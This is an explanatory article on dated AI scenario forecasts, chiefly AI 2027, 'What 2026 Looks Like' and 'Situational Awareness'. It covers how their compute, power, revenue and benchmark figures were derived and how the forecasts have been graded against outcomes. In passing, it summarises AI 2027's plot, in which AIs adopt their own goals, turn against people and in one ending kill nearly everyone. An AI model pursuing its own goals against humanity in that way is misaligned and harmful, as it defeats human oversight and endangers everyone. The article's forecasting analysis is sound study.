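# Specific numbers in AI scenario forecasts, and how they were checked as the dates arrived

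## Why put exact numbers in a story about future AI, and who has done it?

A scenario forecast is a dated story of how artificial intelligence might develop. Its author describes a single sequence of events, season by season or year by year. For example, a company opens a very large data center in late 2025, and its programmers hand part of their work to an AI in early 2026. Some authors also give figures for these dates, such as the computing power of the largest data center, the revenue of the leading company or the score of the best AI on a standard test. When the dates arrive, readers can compare the figures with what happened.

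The fullest example is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published on 3 April 2025. Two earlier works gave fewer or rougher dates and figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 team, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, and Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024.

Exact numbers make a prediction easier to check. Almost any outcome would satisfy the prediction that AI will get much better at coding. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that in mid-2025 AI coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, with automatic tests that check whether the AI's fix works. A best score of 70% at that date would be a clear miss. A grader still has to decide whose reported score counts and when "mid-2025" ends. Forecasters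 call the exact measurement they choose the operationalization of a prediction.

### Three works with dates and figures

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop on AI vignettes, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as settled, and based 2023 on it, continuing year by year to 2026. He remarked that a well-known earlier set of AI stories lacked dates, durations and numbers. His own figures are sparse and mostly round. In the story, the largest AI models of 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the most computation anyone has used for one training run by 2024 is about 5×10^25 operations. By 2025 a giant model needs a tenth of the computation it needed in 2020, and each unit of computation costs a tenth as much, so a billion-dollar job has become a ten-million-dollar one. In 2026 hundreds of millions of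 people talk regularly to chatbots. The story stops there, but Kokotajlo later explained in a comment on the essay that AI took over in his unfinished chapter for 2027.

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is a series of essays that argue from trend lines, so it is a dated forecast with less of a plot than the other two. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and he went on to found an investment firm. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he expected two to three orders of magnitude from bigger computers and about two from better algorithms in the four years after GPT-4, or up to 100,000 times more "effective" computation. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

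Another chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, has a table in which the largest training cluster grows tenfold every two years. Around 2026 it costs tens of billions of dollars and draws 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Around 2030 it costs more than a trillion dollars and draws 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. Extending a trend of revenue doubling every six months, Aschenbrenner also expected one of the big technology companies to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026. He labeled the tables back-of-the-envelope calculations. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned readers about the amount of speculation and projection in the essay.

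AI 2027 grew out of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. He joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 and set up the AI Futures Project, in part to write the sequel. According to the group's *About Us* page, he wrote the content with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specializes in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

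The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Unreliable AI agents appear in 2025. In 2026 OpenBrain's AIs speed up its own research, and in early 2027 China steals the company's best model. Over the rest of that year the AIs improve themselves until they far surpass people. Government officials and OpenBrain's leaders then vote on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

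A panel beside the text shows some of the figures, and the footnotes contain many more. By late 2025, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on a network of data centers with the capacity of 2.5 million high-end chips. The figures for early 2026 include scores on tests of computer use, hacking and research engineering, a trillion-dollar valuation for the company, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. The team used quite different methods for different kinds of figures.

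### The reason for exactness, and its cost

Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in the foreword that they found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague", and that concrete predictions, with public disagreement from other people, "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right." They offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who persuaded them to change their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

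Kokotajlo's 2021 essay shows that a prediction is harder to check without a number. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him year by year. He had predicted that chatbots would have hundreds of millions of users, and he could say at once that this was too low, because the real number was in the billions. He had also predicted that many new chip factories would relieve the chip shortage in 2024. He accepted that this was probably too optimistic, but thought it was "insufficiently quantitative to really judge".

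Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely. If a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. AI 2027 acknowledges in its foreword that it depicts one of many possible futures. In an interview with Filan (2026), *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that on the largest questions, such as timing and whether the AIs turn against people, the team tried to write what it thought most likely. On narrower questions, it picked something specific and expected to be wrong. He recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs adopt in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

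Lifland also pointed out that an author who always writes down the likeliest next step will end up with too few surprises. Suppose a startling event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The author will leave it out every month, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few surprises for this reason, though he added that each surprise gives critics something to attack.

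Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of AI 2027 had read like science fiction to her and many others, and asked what a story offers that ordinary forecasting does not. Ordinary forecasters put probabilities on separate, narrowly worded questions. Kokotajlo answered that he sees scenarios as a complement to forecasting, and that writing out every step can show that an idea is more plausible than it seemed, or expose a gap nobody can fill. Exact figures may make a reaction like Collier's worse, since "2.5 million chips" looks like knowledge, while the PDF edition warns that much of the content is guesswork. A single figure also doesn't show how sure its author is, so readers need the range of outcomes the author considered and the probability of each.

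### Mode, median and the year in the title

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 100%. The mode is the single most likely outcome. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
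|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 | 7% | 70% |
| Later or never | 30% | |

The mode is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029, so the median is two years later. This forecaster could set a story in 2027, call 2027 the most likely year, and still think there was a 70% chance that the milestone wouldn't arrive by the end of that year. Such a forecast is right-skewed, meaning that it has a long tail of later dates. Forecasts of AI milestones usually have this shape because obstacles can delay an event by decades, but it can't arrive earlier than today. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

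When the team began writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year (his mode) and, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, in which events move faster than in about four out of five of the futures the team considered possible.

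Many readers missed the distinction between the mode and the median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new median, which exaggerated how much its forecast had changed. Its medians did move later during 2025, and have since moved both earlier and later.

### What the figures measure

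Forecasters measure the size of a training run, the process that produces an AI model, in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Kokotajlo and colleagues put GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, at 3×10^23 FLOP, GPT-4 at 2×10^25, and OpenBrain's fictional Agent-1 at 4×10^27, or 200 times GPT-4. Even the figures for real models are often outsiders' estimates. Aschenbrenner's table lists GPT-4 at 8×10^24 to 4×10^25 FLOP, a fivefold range.

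Forecasters measure computing capacity by counting chips. Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert the counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Aschenbrenner, for example, worked from outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An H100 is two to three times as fast, so that cluster equals about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

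Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than revenue for the calendar year. A firm whose monthly revenue climbs steadily from $100 million in January to $200 million in December takes in about $1.8 billion over the year, but its annualized revenue in December is $2.4 billion. Comparing a predicted figure with a reported one therefore requires checking that both use the same measure.

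An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, popularized the measure for coding. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because it succeeds that often only on shorter tasks.

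The speedup figures are the easiest to misread because the same AI can have several, depending on what is measured. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. AI research speedup is how many times faster AI progress goes because AI helps with the research, and its size depends on how much of that progress the forecaster counts. Suppose a research team spends half its time coding and half on experiments, and AI triples the speed of coding but doesn't speed up the experiments. The team's research then goes 1.5 times as fast. AI progress also comes from bigger computers, which this help does not affect. If computers and algorithms contribute equally, as in Aschenbrenner's trend lines, overall progress goes only 1.25 times as fast. The 1.5x speedup in AI 2027 for early 2026 covers algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that get more out of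 the same computation.

Pace of progress measures how fast reality is moving relative to a scenario. A pace of 1x is on schedule, and a quantity that was predicted to double in one year but took two has a pace of 0.5x. The AI Futures Project has graded AI 2027 this way more than once, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put reality at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

### The milestones

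The most consequential dates in AI 2027 and its follow-ups are for successive milestones, each defined by what an AI can do inside the company that builds it.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The AI can do all AI research and development, which makes human researchers obsolete |
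| Superintelligent AI Researcher | The AI's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The definition of the Automated Coder comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the other three definitions come from its December 2025 model. The original scenario had a similar but slightly more demanding coding milestone, the Superhuman Coder, which the group tried to date in a supplement called *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The first two of the four milestones differ mostly in research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. An AI could write all of a company's code and still be poor at deciding what code to write.

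All of these are harder to check than a test score. The AI may exist inside a company for months before outsiders hear of it, and managers may never have to choose between losing their engineers and losing their AI, so their preference may never be tested.

The AI Futures Project uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI as its working definition of AGI, so its authors' dates for AGI normally refer to that row of the table. Their dates for the Automated Coder or Superhuman Coder refer to an earlier event. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast was 2030 for the Superhuman Coder and 2031 for AGI.

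## Which numbers did AI 2027 state, and how were they worked out?

Besides the panel and the footnotes, the AI 2027 website has supplements that explain how the team reached its figures. The main one on hardware and money, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), estimates how many AI chips the world would make, what share the leading company would control, and what that company would train, spend and earn. The team restated several of its predictions in early 2026, when it graded them in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

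The table below lists the main figures from these places by date. They are for OpenBrain unless the entry names someone else. The speedups in the last column cover algorithmic progress only.

| Date | Computing and power | Money | AI ability and research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to June 2025 | World stock: 10 million H100-equivalents | Valuation $500 billion | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, 65% on OSWorld |
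| Late 2025 | Agent-0: 10^27 FLOP. Agent-1: 4×10^27 FLOP. Data centers: 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 2 gigawatts (GW) | Annualized revenue $18 billion; $100 billion spent on the data centers so far | |
| Early 2026 | | Valuation $1 trillion; yearly data center spending by the whole industry $400 billion | 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench, 1.3 on RE-Bench; 1.5x |
| Mid-2026 | China: 3 million H100-equivalents, about 12% of the world's stock | | |
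| Late 2026 | OpenBrain 6 GW; AI worldwide 38 GW | Revenue $45 billion for the year, or $55 billion annualized; computing costs $40 billion; valuation $2.5 trillion; stock market up 30% in the year | 1.9x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2: 2×10^28 FLOP by the end of its training in March | $4 billion a year for people who record themselves doing long tasks | 3x |
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person | | Superhuman Coder; 4x |
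| Mid-2027 | | Annualized revenue $100 billion | 10x |
| October 2027 | | Revenue $191 billion a year; valuation $8 trillion | |
| December 2027 | World stock: 100 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenBrain uses 15% to 20%. OpenBrain 10 GW; AI worldwide 60 GW | Revenue $140 billion and computing costs $100 billion for the year | 2,000x, in the ending where the race continues |

Three tests first appear in the last column. OSWorld tests basic computer tasks, Cybench tests hacking, and RE-Bench tests AI research engineering. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared each early 2026 score with human performance. An AI with 85% on Cybench would match a top professional team on hacking tasks that take the team four hours, and an AI with 1.3 on RE-Bench would match top experts given eight hours. The OSWorld comparison is inconsistent, because one footnote puts a skilled non-expert at 70% and another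 at 80%. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they based the 2025 and 2026 figures largely on extending straight lines through past data, including benchmark scores. The footnotes give the resulting scores but not the calculation.

### The panel beside the text

On the website, the panel changes as the reader scrolls, so every passage has figures for its own date. The PDF has a small chart in the margin at the start of each chapter. The website also has "key metrics" boxes for whole years, and the 6 GW and 38 GW in the table come from the 2026 box.

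The panel is more detailed than the research behind it. Dean's supplement has one revenue figure per year, but the panel shows revenue of $191 billion a year for October 2027. Someone had to fill in the months between the yearly estimates, so the last digits of that number add no information. The $500 billion valuation for June 2025 probably also comes from the panel. The PDF first gives OpenBrain's valuation for early 2026, at $1 trillion, yet the team later graded itself on the June 2025 figure.

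### The world's stock of AI chips

The best-documented number is the growth of the world's computing capacity for AI. Counting only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100, Dean put the world's total at about 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 10 million when he published, and he projected 100 million by December 2027. He split the growth into how much better each chip becomes and how many chips the factories make.

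For the first part, Dean used a trend measured by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. The efficiency of AI chips, meaning performance for a given area of silicon, has grown 1.35x a year. Dean checked this against the plans of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and he expected its Rubin chip, which he thought would be in wide use by 2027, to perform 6×10^15. About 2.4x of that sixfold gain would come from Rubin's larger area. That leaves a gain of 6 / 2.4 = 2.5x over three years, which matches the trend, since 1.35^3 is also about 2.5.

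For the second part, Dean looked for the step in manufacturing that would limit production. He considered three:

- **Silicon wafers.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, used at most 3% of its two most advanced production lines for them in 2023. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need only about 40% of those lines by 2027, so Dean concluded that wafers wouldn't be the limit until after 2027.
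- **Advanced packaging.** This step connects the processor to its memory closely enough for data to move between them at high speed. TSMC had reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5x in 2024 and planned to expand it by 1.6x a year through 2026.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and the Korean firm SK Hynix supplied about 60% of it. Factories had expanded production 2.5x in 2024, but SK Hynix expected demand to grow only 1.6x a year from then on.

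Dean expected packaging and memory to be the limits, and estimated both the same way. He guessed that the suppliers would beat their plans and double capacity every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips need more complicated packages and taller memory stacks, which are harder to make. This gives about 1.65x a year. The two adjustments almost cancel, so his figure is close to the 1.6x that the suppliers had announced.

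Multiplying the two parts gives 1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23, which Dean rounded to 2.25x a year. Over three years that is a factor of 11.4, which takes 8.5 million H100-equivalents to about 97 million. His year-by-year estimates are:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, counted as H100-sized pieces of silicon | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Average efficiency (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
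| New capacity in H100-equivalents | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock at the end of the year | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Spending on AI data centers | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

Each number in the third row is roughly the product of the two above it. The factories make 60% of the final stock in 2027, so checks made in 2025 and 2026 can show whether the growth rate is right but cover less than half of the chips in the forecast.

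### The leading company's share

OpenBrain's capacity grows faster than the world's because its share of the chips also grows. Dean based OpenBrain's figures on OpenAI. He estimated from reports of OpenAI's costs that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024 and 460,000 by the end of the year, about 5% of the world's stock. He expected the leading company to use 15% to 20% by the end of 2027.

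A rise from 5% to 20% in three years is a little under 1.6x a year, and Dean used 1.5x. The company's total growth is then 2.25 × 1.5, or about 3.4x a year. At that rate, capacity grows by a factor of 39 in the three years from December 2024, which is the "40x" in his summary. Elsewhere in the supplement, he wrote that leading AI companies would have 20 to 40 times as much capacity.

The leader's growing share of AI chips is a weaker input than the growing total stock. The share depends on who can raise money and who gives up chips, and no trend line exists for that. Dean expected Microsoft and Amazon to build aggressively for OpenAI and Anthropic, Google to raise the share of its chips used to develop advanced AI from about 30% to 90%, and smaller users' share to shrink. If the leader had kept its 5% share, its capacity would have grown only 11x by the end of 2027, to about 5 million H100-equivalents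 instead of 15 to 20 million.

### From chips to a training run

The size of Agent-1's training run follows from the stock, the share, and an assumption about how the company divides its chips between uses. Dean estimated that OpenAI spent about 40% of its computing on training runs in 2024, and he kept that proportion for 2025 and 2026. Agent-1 trains from July 2025 to February 2026. During those months the world has 18 million H100-equivalents on average, and OpenBrain uses 9% of them:

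18 million × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

At 10^15 operations a second for about 21 million seconds, those chips could perform 1.4×10^28 operations. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Dean assumed that the company gets 30% of the theoretical maximum, or about 4×10^27 FLOP, the figure in the story. The same method gives about 2×10^28 FLOP for Agent-2, assuming that the company holds 14% of a stock of 38 million chips and uses 36% of its chips for a full year of training.

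Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that OpenBrain's new data centers would be able to train a model with 10^28 FLOP, "a thousand times more than GPT-4." This is a mistake, because by their own figure of 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, it is 500 times more. Agent-2's eventual 2×10^28 FLOP is a thousand times more.

### Power and costs

The power figures come almost directly from the chip counts. Dean estimated that a data center needed 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent in 2024, and expected this to fall to 750 in 2025 and 550 in 2027 as chips became more efficient. At 750 watts each, OpenBrain's 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 would need about 1.9 GW, which rounds to the story's 2 GW. At 550 watts each, its 15 to 20 million at the end of 2027 would need 8 to 11 GW, and Dean's summary gives 10 GW. He estimated that all AI data centers in the United States would need about 50 GW by then, or roughly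 3.5% of the country's generating capacity.

The 2.5 million figure is harder to match. If the company's capacity grows 3.4x a year from 460,000 at the end of 2024, it reaches about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. The story therefore puts OpenBrain's data centers around half a year ahead of the supplement's average trend.

Dean estimated how fast the company's computing costs would grow by dividing the growth in computing by the growth in performance per dollar. He had computing growing 3.4x a year and performance per dollar about 1.4x, so costs grow about 2.4x a year. He started from a *New York Times* report that OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024, and projected costs of $6 billion for 2024, $16 billion for 2025, $40 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027. These grow slightly faster than 2.4x a year because he expected spending to rise fastest at first.

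### Revenue and valuation

Dean projected revenue from past sales rather than from the number of chips. He started with OpenAI's sales of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assumed that growth would slow a little each year. That gives $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. The revenue and compute forecasts are connected because someone has to pay for the chips. Projected revenue is below computing costs in 2025 and above them from 2026.

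Growth of that kind needs a reason, and the team's was AI agents that companies would pay for as they pay for staff. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped write parts of AI 2027, worked out what the business would have to look like. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) describes how OpenAI could go from about $7 billion in annualized revenue to $100 billion by mid-2027:

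| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Assistants for company staff | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Agents that do whole jobs | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion |

The three revenue lines for 2027 add up to $94.5 billion, although the accompanying text gives a total of $99 billion. Revenue from agents would have to grow 125-fold and make up two thirds of the total. FutureSearch thought there was no other possible way to reach $100 billion by then. It also found that the record time for a company to reach $100 billion in annual revenue has been falling by about 40% per decade, and that OpenAI could continue that trend.

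FutureSearch started from the $100 billion revenue figure and looked for a way to reach it. This tests whether the number is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast. FutureSearch published its full forecast of OpenAI's 2027 revenue separately. It also assumed that AI would keep improving at recent rates until agents could do complex office work reliably, so a reader who doubts AI 2027's account of AI progress has little reason to accept the revenue figures for 2027.

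Dean's supplement has no projection of OpenBrain's valuation, but the valuations in AI 2027 stay in fairly steady proportion to revenue. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the team published, on annualized revenue of about $7 billion, a ratio of 43. In the story the ratio is about 55 in early 2026, using the $18 billion revenue figure from the end of 2025, then 45 at the end of 2026 and 42 in October 2027. The team may have carried the early 2025 ratio forward. In that case the valuation forecast adds only one assumption to the revenue forecast, that investors would stay as enthusiastic as they were.

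### Where the authors' pages disagree

Several figures differ from one page to another, or between parts of the same page.

| Quantity | Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2026 | $45 billion for the calendar year | Kokotajlo and colleagues, website box for 2026; Dean, revenue projection |
| | $50 billion annualized, end of year | Dean, passage on who owns the chips |
| | $55 billion annualized | AI Futures Project, grading of 2025 |
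| Computing costs, 2026 | $30 billion | Dean, breakdown of how the company uses its chips |
| | $40 billion | Dean, cost projection; Kokotajlo and colleagues, website box |
| Power for AI worldwide, 2026 | 29 GW | Dean, chip production forecast |
| | 38 GW | Kokotajlo and colleagues, website box |
| Yearly growth of the leader's share | 1.5x | Dean, summary |
| | 1.4x | Dean, section on training runs |

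Some of these gaps matter little. Using 1.4x instead of 1.5x lowers the growth in the leading company's capacity over three years from 40x to about 31x, which is still inside Dean's looser range.

The revenue figures matter more, because a grader has to pick one. They disagree even after allowing for the difference between annualized and calendar-year revenue. If annualized revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion at the end of 2026, the company would take in about $33 billion during 2026. To take in $45 billion from the same starting point, it would have to end the year at an annualized rate of around $90 billion. The calendar-year figure of $45 billion is therefore a much harder target than the annualized figure of $55 billion, even though it is lower.

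### Which figures depend on the story

Dean wrote that the first two of his supplement's five sections, on chip production and on who gets the chips, are "relatively informed and independent of the AI 2027 scenario." He called the other three "far more conditional" on the scenario's rapid progress. They cover how the company uses its chips, how many AI researchers it can run, and its training runs, costs, revenue and power. So someone who thinks AI 2027 is far too fast could still accept the 100 million H100-equivalents and the leader's 15% to 20% share, but should give less weight to the $140 billion in revenue.

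The division isn't strict. Dean raised the average efficiency of chips made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100, because in the story AIs help to design chips that year. Without the increase, factories would add about 55 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 60 million. The leader's share also depends on revenue, because Dean used the $50 billion in annualized revenue to justify his expectation that the company would begin building its own data centers in late 2026. His labels don't follow the division either. He marked only the section on how the company uses its chips as a "best guess", and labeled the last two sections "uncertain but informed", like the first two.

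Later figures, such as the number of AI workers in 2027, depend heavily on events in the plot. Dean assumed that the company uses 6% of its capacity to run AIs that do research, on chips that it designs itself and builds in 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, takes up 5 terabytes, and about 11 terabytes are left for the working notes of the copies running at the same time. One chip can then run 440 copies, each producing 45 tokens (word fragments) a second. Running fewer copies makes each one faster, up to about 1,350 tokens a second. For early 2027 Dean chose a point in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips. By the end of the year the figures are 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, partly because the AIs' own research has cut the model to a fifth of its size.

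The research speedups for 2027 rise from 4x in the first quarter to 10x, 50x and finally 2,000x, and they can't be calculated from chip counts. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the 4x an "uncertain best guess", which they based on a separate supplement about how fast AI would improve once it could do its own research. They warned that their forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, because from 2027 AI begins to change the trends they were extending. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything during 2027. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

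## How can the numbers in a story be graded?

Most of AI 2027's dates for 2025 and 2026 have now passed. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay covers 2022 to 2026, so readers can check nearly all of it too. There are four ways to grade the numbers, and they can give the same work quite different grades.

| Method | What the grader does | What the grade looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Splits the text into claims and marks each one right, partly right or wrong | 19 right out of 35 |
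| Driver audit | Breaks a predicted trend into its causes and measures each one | Computing power is half an order of magnitude behind |
| Pace of progress | Compares the dates on which the story and reality reached the same value | 0.65x |
| Probability score | Compares stated probabilities with what happened | An average error of 0.12 |

### Verdicts on single claims

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers the chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its author scored every claim that could count as a prediction from 0 (unambiguously wrong) to 2 (unambiguously right), with 1 for ambiguous claims and near misses.

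| Verdict | Chapter on 2022 | Chapter on 2023 | Chapter on 2024 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The published totals, 8 ambiguous or partly right claims and 6 wrong ones, contain an addition error. The share of fully correct predictions falls from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. A decline is natural in a story where each year builds on the one before.

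A count of hits treats easy and hard predictions alike, so the author also scored difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The research group Arb, which devised the scales, calls the product of the two scores "smartness". Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 out of a possible 10, and the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50 in Arb's earlier study. Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster.

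The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts, relying mostly on intuition and a few quick searches. A vague claim like "The hype is building" counts as much as the prediction that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5×10^25 FLOP. The grader first compared that figure with a model trained on 3.5×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. A reader pointed out that xAI had trained Grok-2 on about 3×10^25 FLOP, and the grader accepted the correction.

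Graders also disagree about the same claim. Kokotajlo wrote that companies in 2024 wouldn't train anything substantially bigger than the previous year's models. The 2025 evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions. When Collier reviewed the essay with him a year later, she counted it as a miss because companies had trained some bigger models, and he agreed.

Verdicts also hide the direction of an error. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander listed three mistakes in the 2021 essay:

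- The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. Kokotajlo had put this in mid-2024.
- AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022. Kokotajlo had put this in 2025.
- A rise in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen.

Two of these predictions have the right event in the wrong year, and both events happened earlier than predicted. Kokotajlo published in August 2021 and expected the export controls in about 34 months, but they arrived in about 15. Someone who only marks this prediction wrong will learn that the essay was unreliable, but not that the controls arrived in less than half the predicted time.

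A single mark also can't record everything about the Diplomacy case. The event came early, but by a different route than Kokotajlo expected and with a caveat about the conditions of play. He expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and this training to produce AI agents. He told Collier that this was "totally wrong", because companies built agents by training on coding, mathematics and web research. He also recalled that the 2022 system, Cicero, played people who didn't know their opponent was an AI, and that its makers thought players who knew could have tricked it.

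Two years after "Situational Awareness", in mid-2026, a scorecard posted on an online forum sorted eight of Aschenbrenner's main claims into four verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| On track (3) | AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026; effective computation grows at the predicted rate; investment accelerates toward a trillion dollars |
| Wrong (1) | Open-source AI fades, and secret algorithms give the United States a lasting lead |
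| Open (2) | AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027; the US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early (2) | An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029; superintelligence and a decisive military advantage in the 2030s |

The one "wrong" verdict depends on how the claim is read. By mid-2026, Chinese models that anyone can download were three to six months behind the best private ones. Aschenbrenner could reply that the best models are still private. The scorer graded the broader reading because the essay's advice to guard AI models like state secrets depends on it. The scorer also committed to reopening the verdict if the gap grew past about 18 months for two generations of models.

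The choice of claims matters as much as the verdicts. The eight graded claims don't include Aschenbrenner's prediction that a company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026, although the scorer wrote that revenue was well behind it. Including it would have raised the number of misses from one to two. The scorer also relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for evidence and drafting, and built on an earlier evaluation, *How did Leopold do?* (2026), which used Claude for the analysis and Google's Gemini to criticize it, so the two gradings are not independent.

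Even after every verdict is settled, the summary percentage depends on which predictions are counted and whether partial hits get credit. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from AI 2027 and marks 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The 27 are 51% of all the predictions, 61% of the testable ones and 87% of those with a clear verdict. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, has 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The same half credit would raise the 2021 essay's score from 54% to 67%.

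### Auditing the causes of a trend

Aschenbrenner's argument is arithmetic, so it can be checked differently, by comparing each of its parts with public data. He expected three drivers to add about half an order of magnitude each per year: bigger computers, better algorithms, and "unhobbling", which covers later improvements such as teaching a model to reason step by step or use tools. A reader posted an audit of all three in June 2025.

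The audit's curve for computing power starts from GPT-4 in March 2023:

expected FLOP = 2.1×10^25 × 10^(0.5 × years since March 2023)

The curve reaches about 2.6×10^26 FLOP by May 2025. A speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released that month, was 1.5×10^26, which is 0.24 orders of magnitude below the curve. Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model still in training, was 0.76 orders of magnitude below it on the lowest estimate, and xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 above it.

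The starting point is uncertain by nearly as much as the largest of these gaps. Aschenbrenner's fivefold range for GPT-4 equals 0.7 orders of magnitude, or 1.4 years of growth on his trend line.

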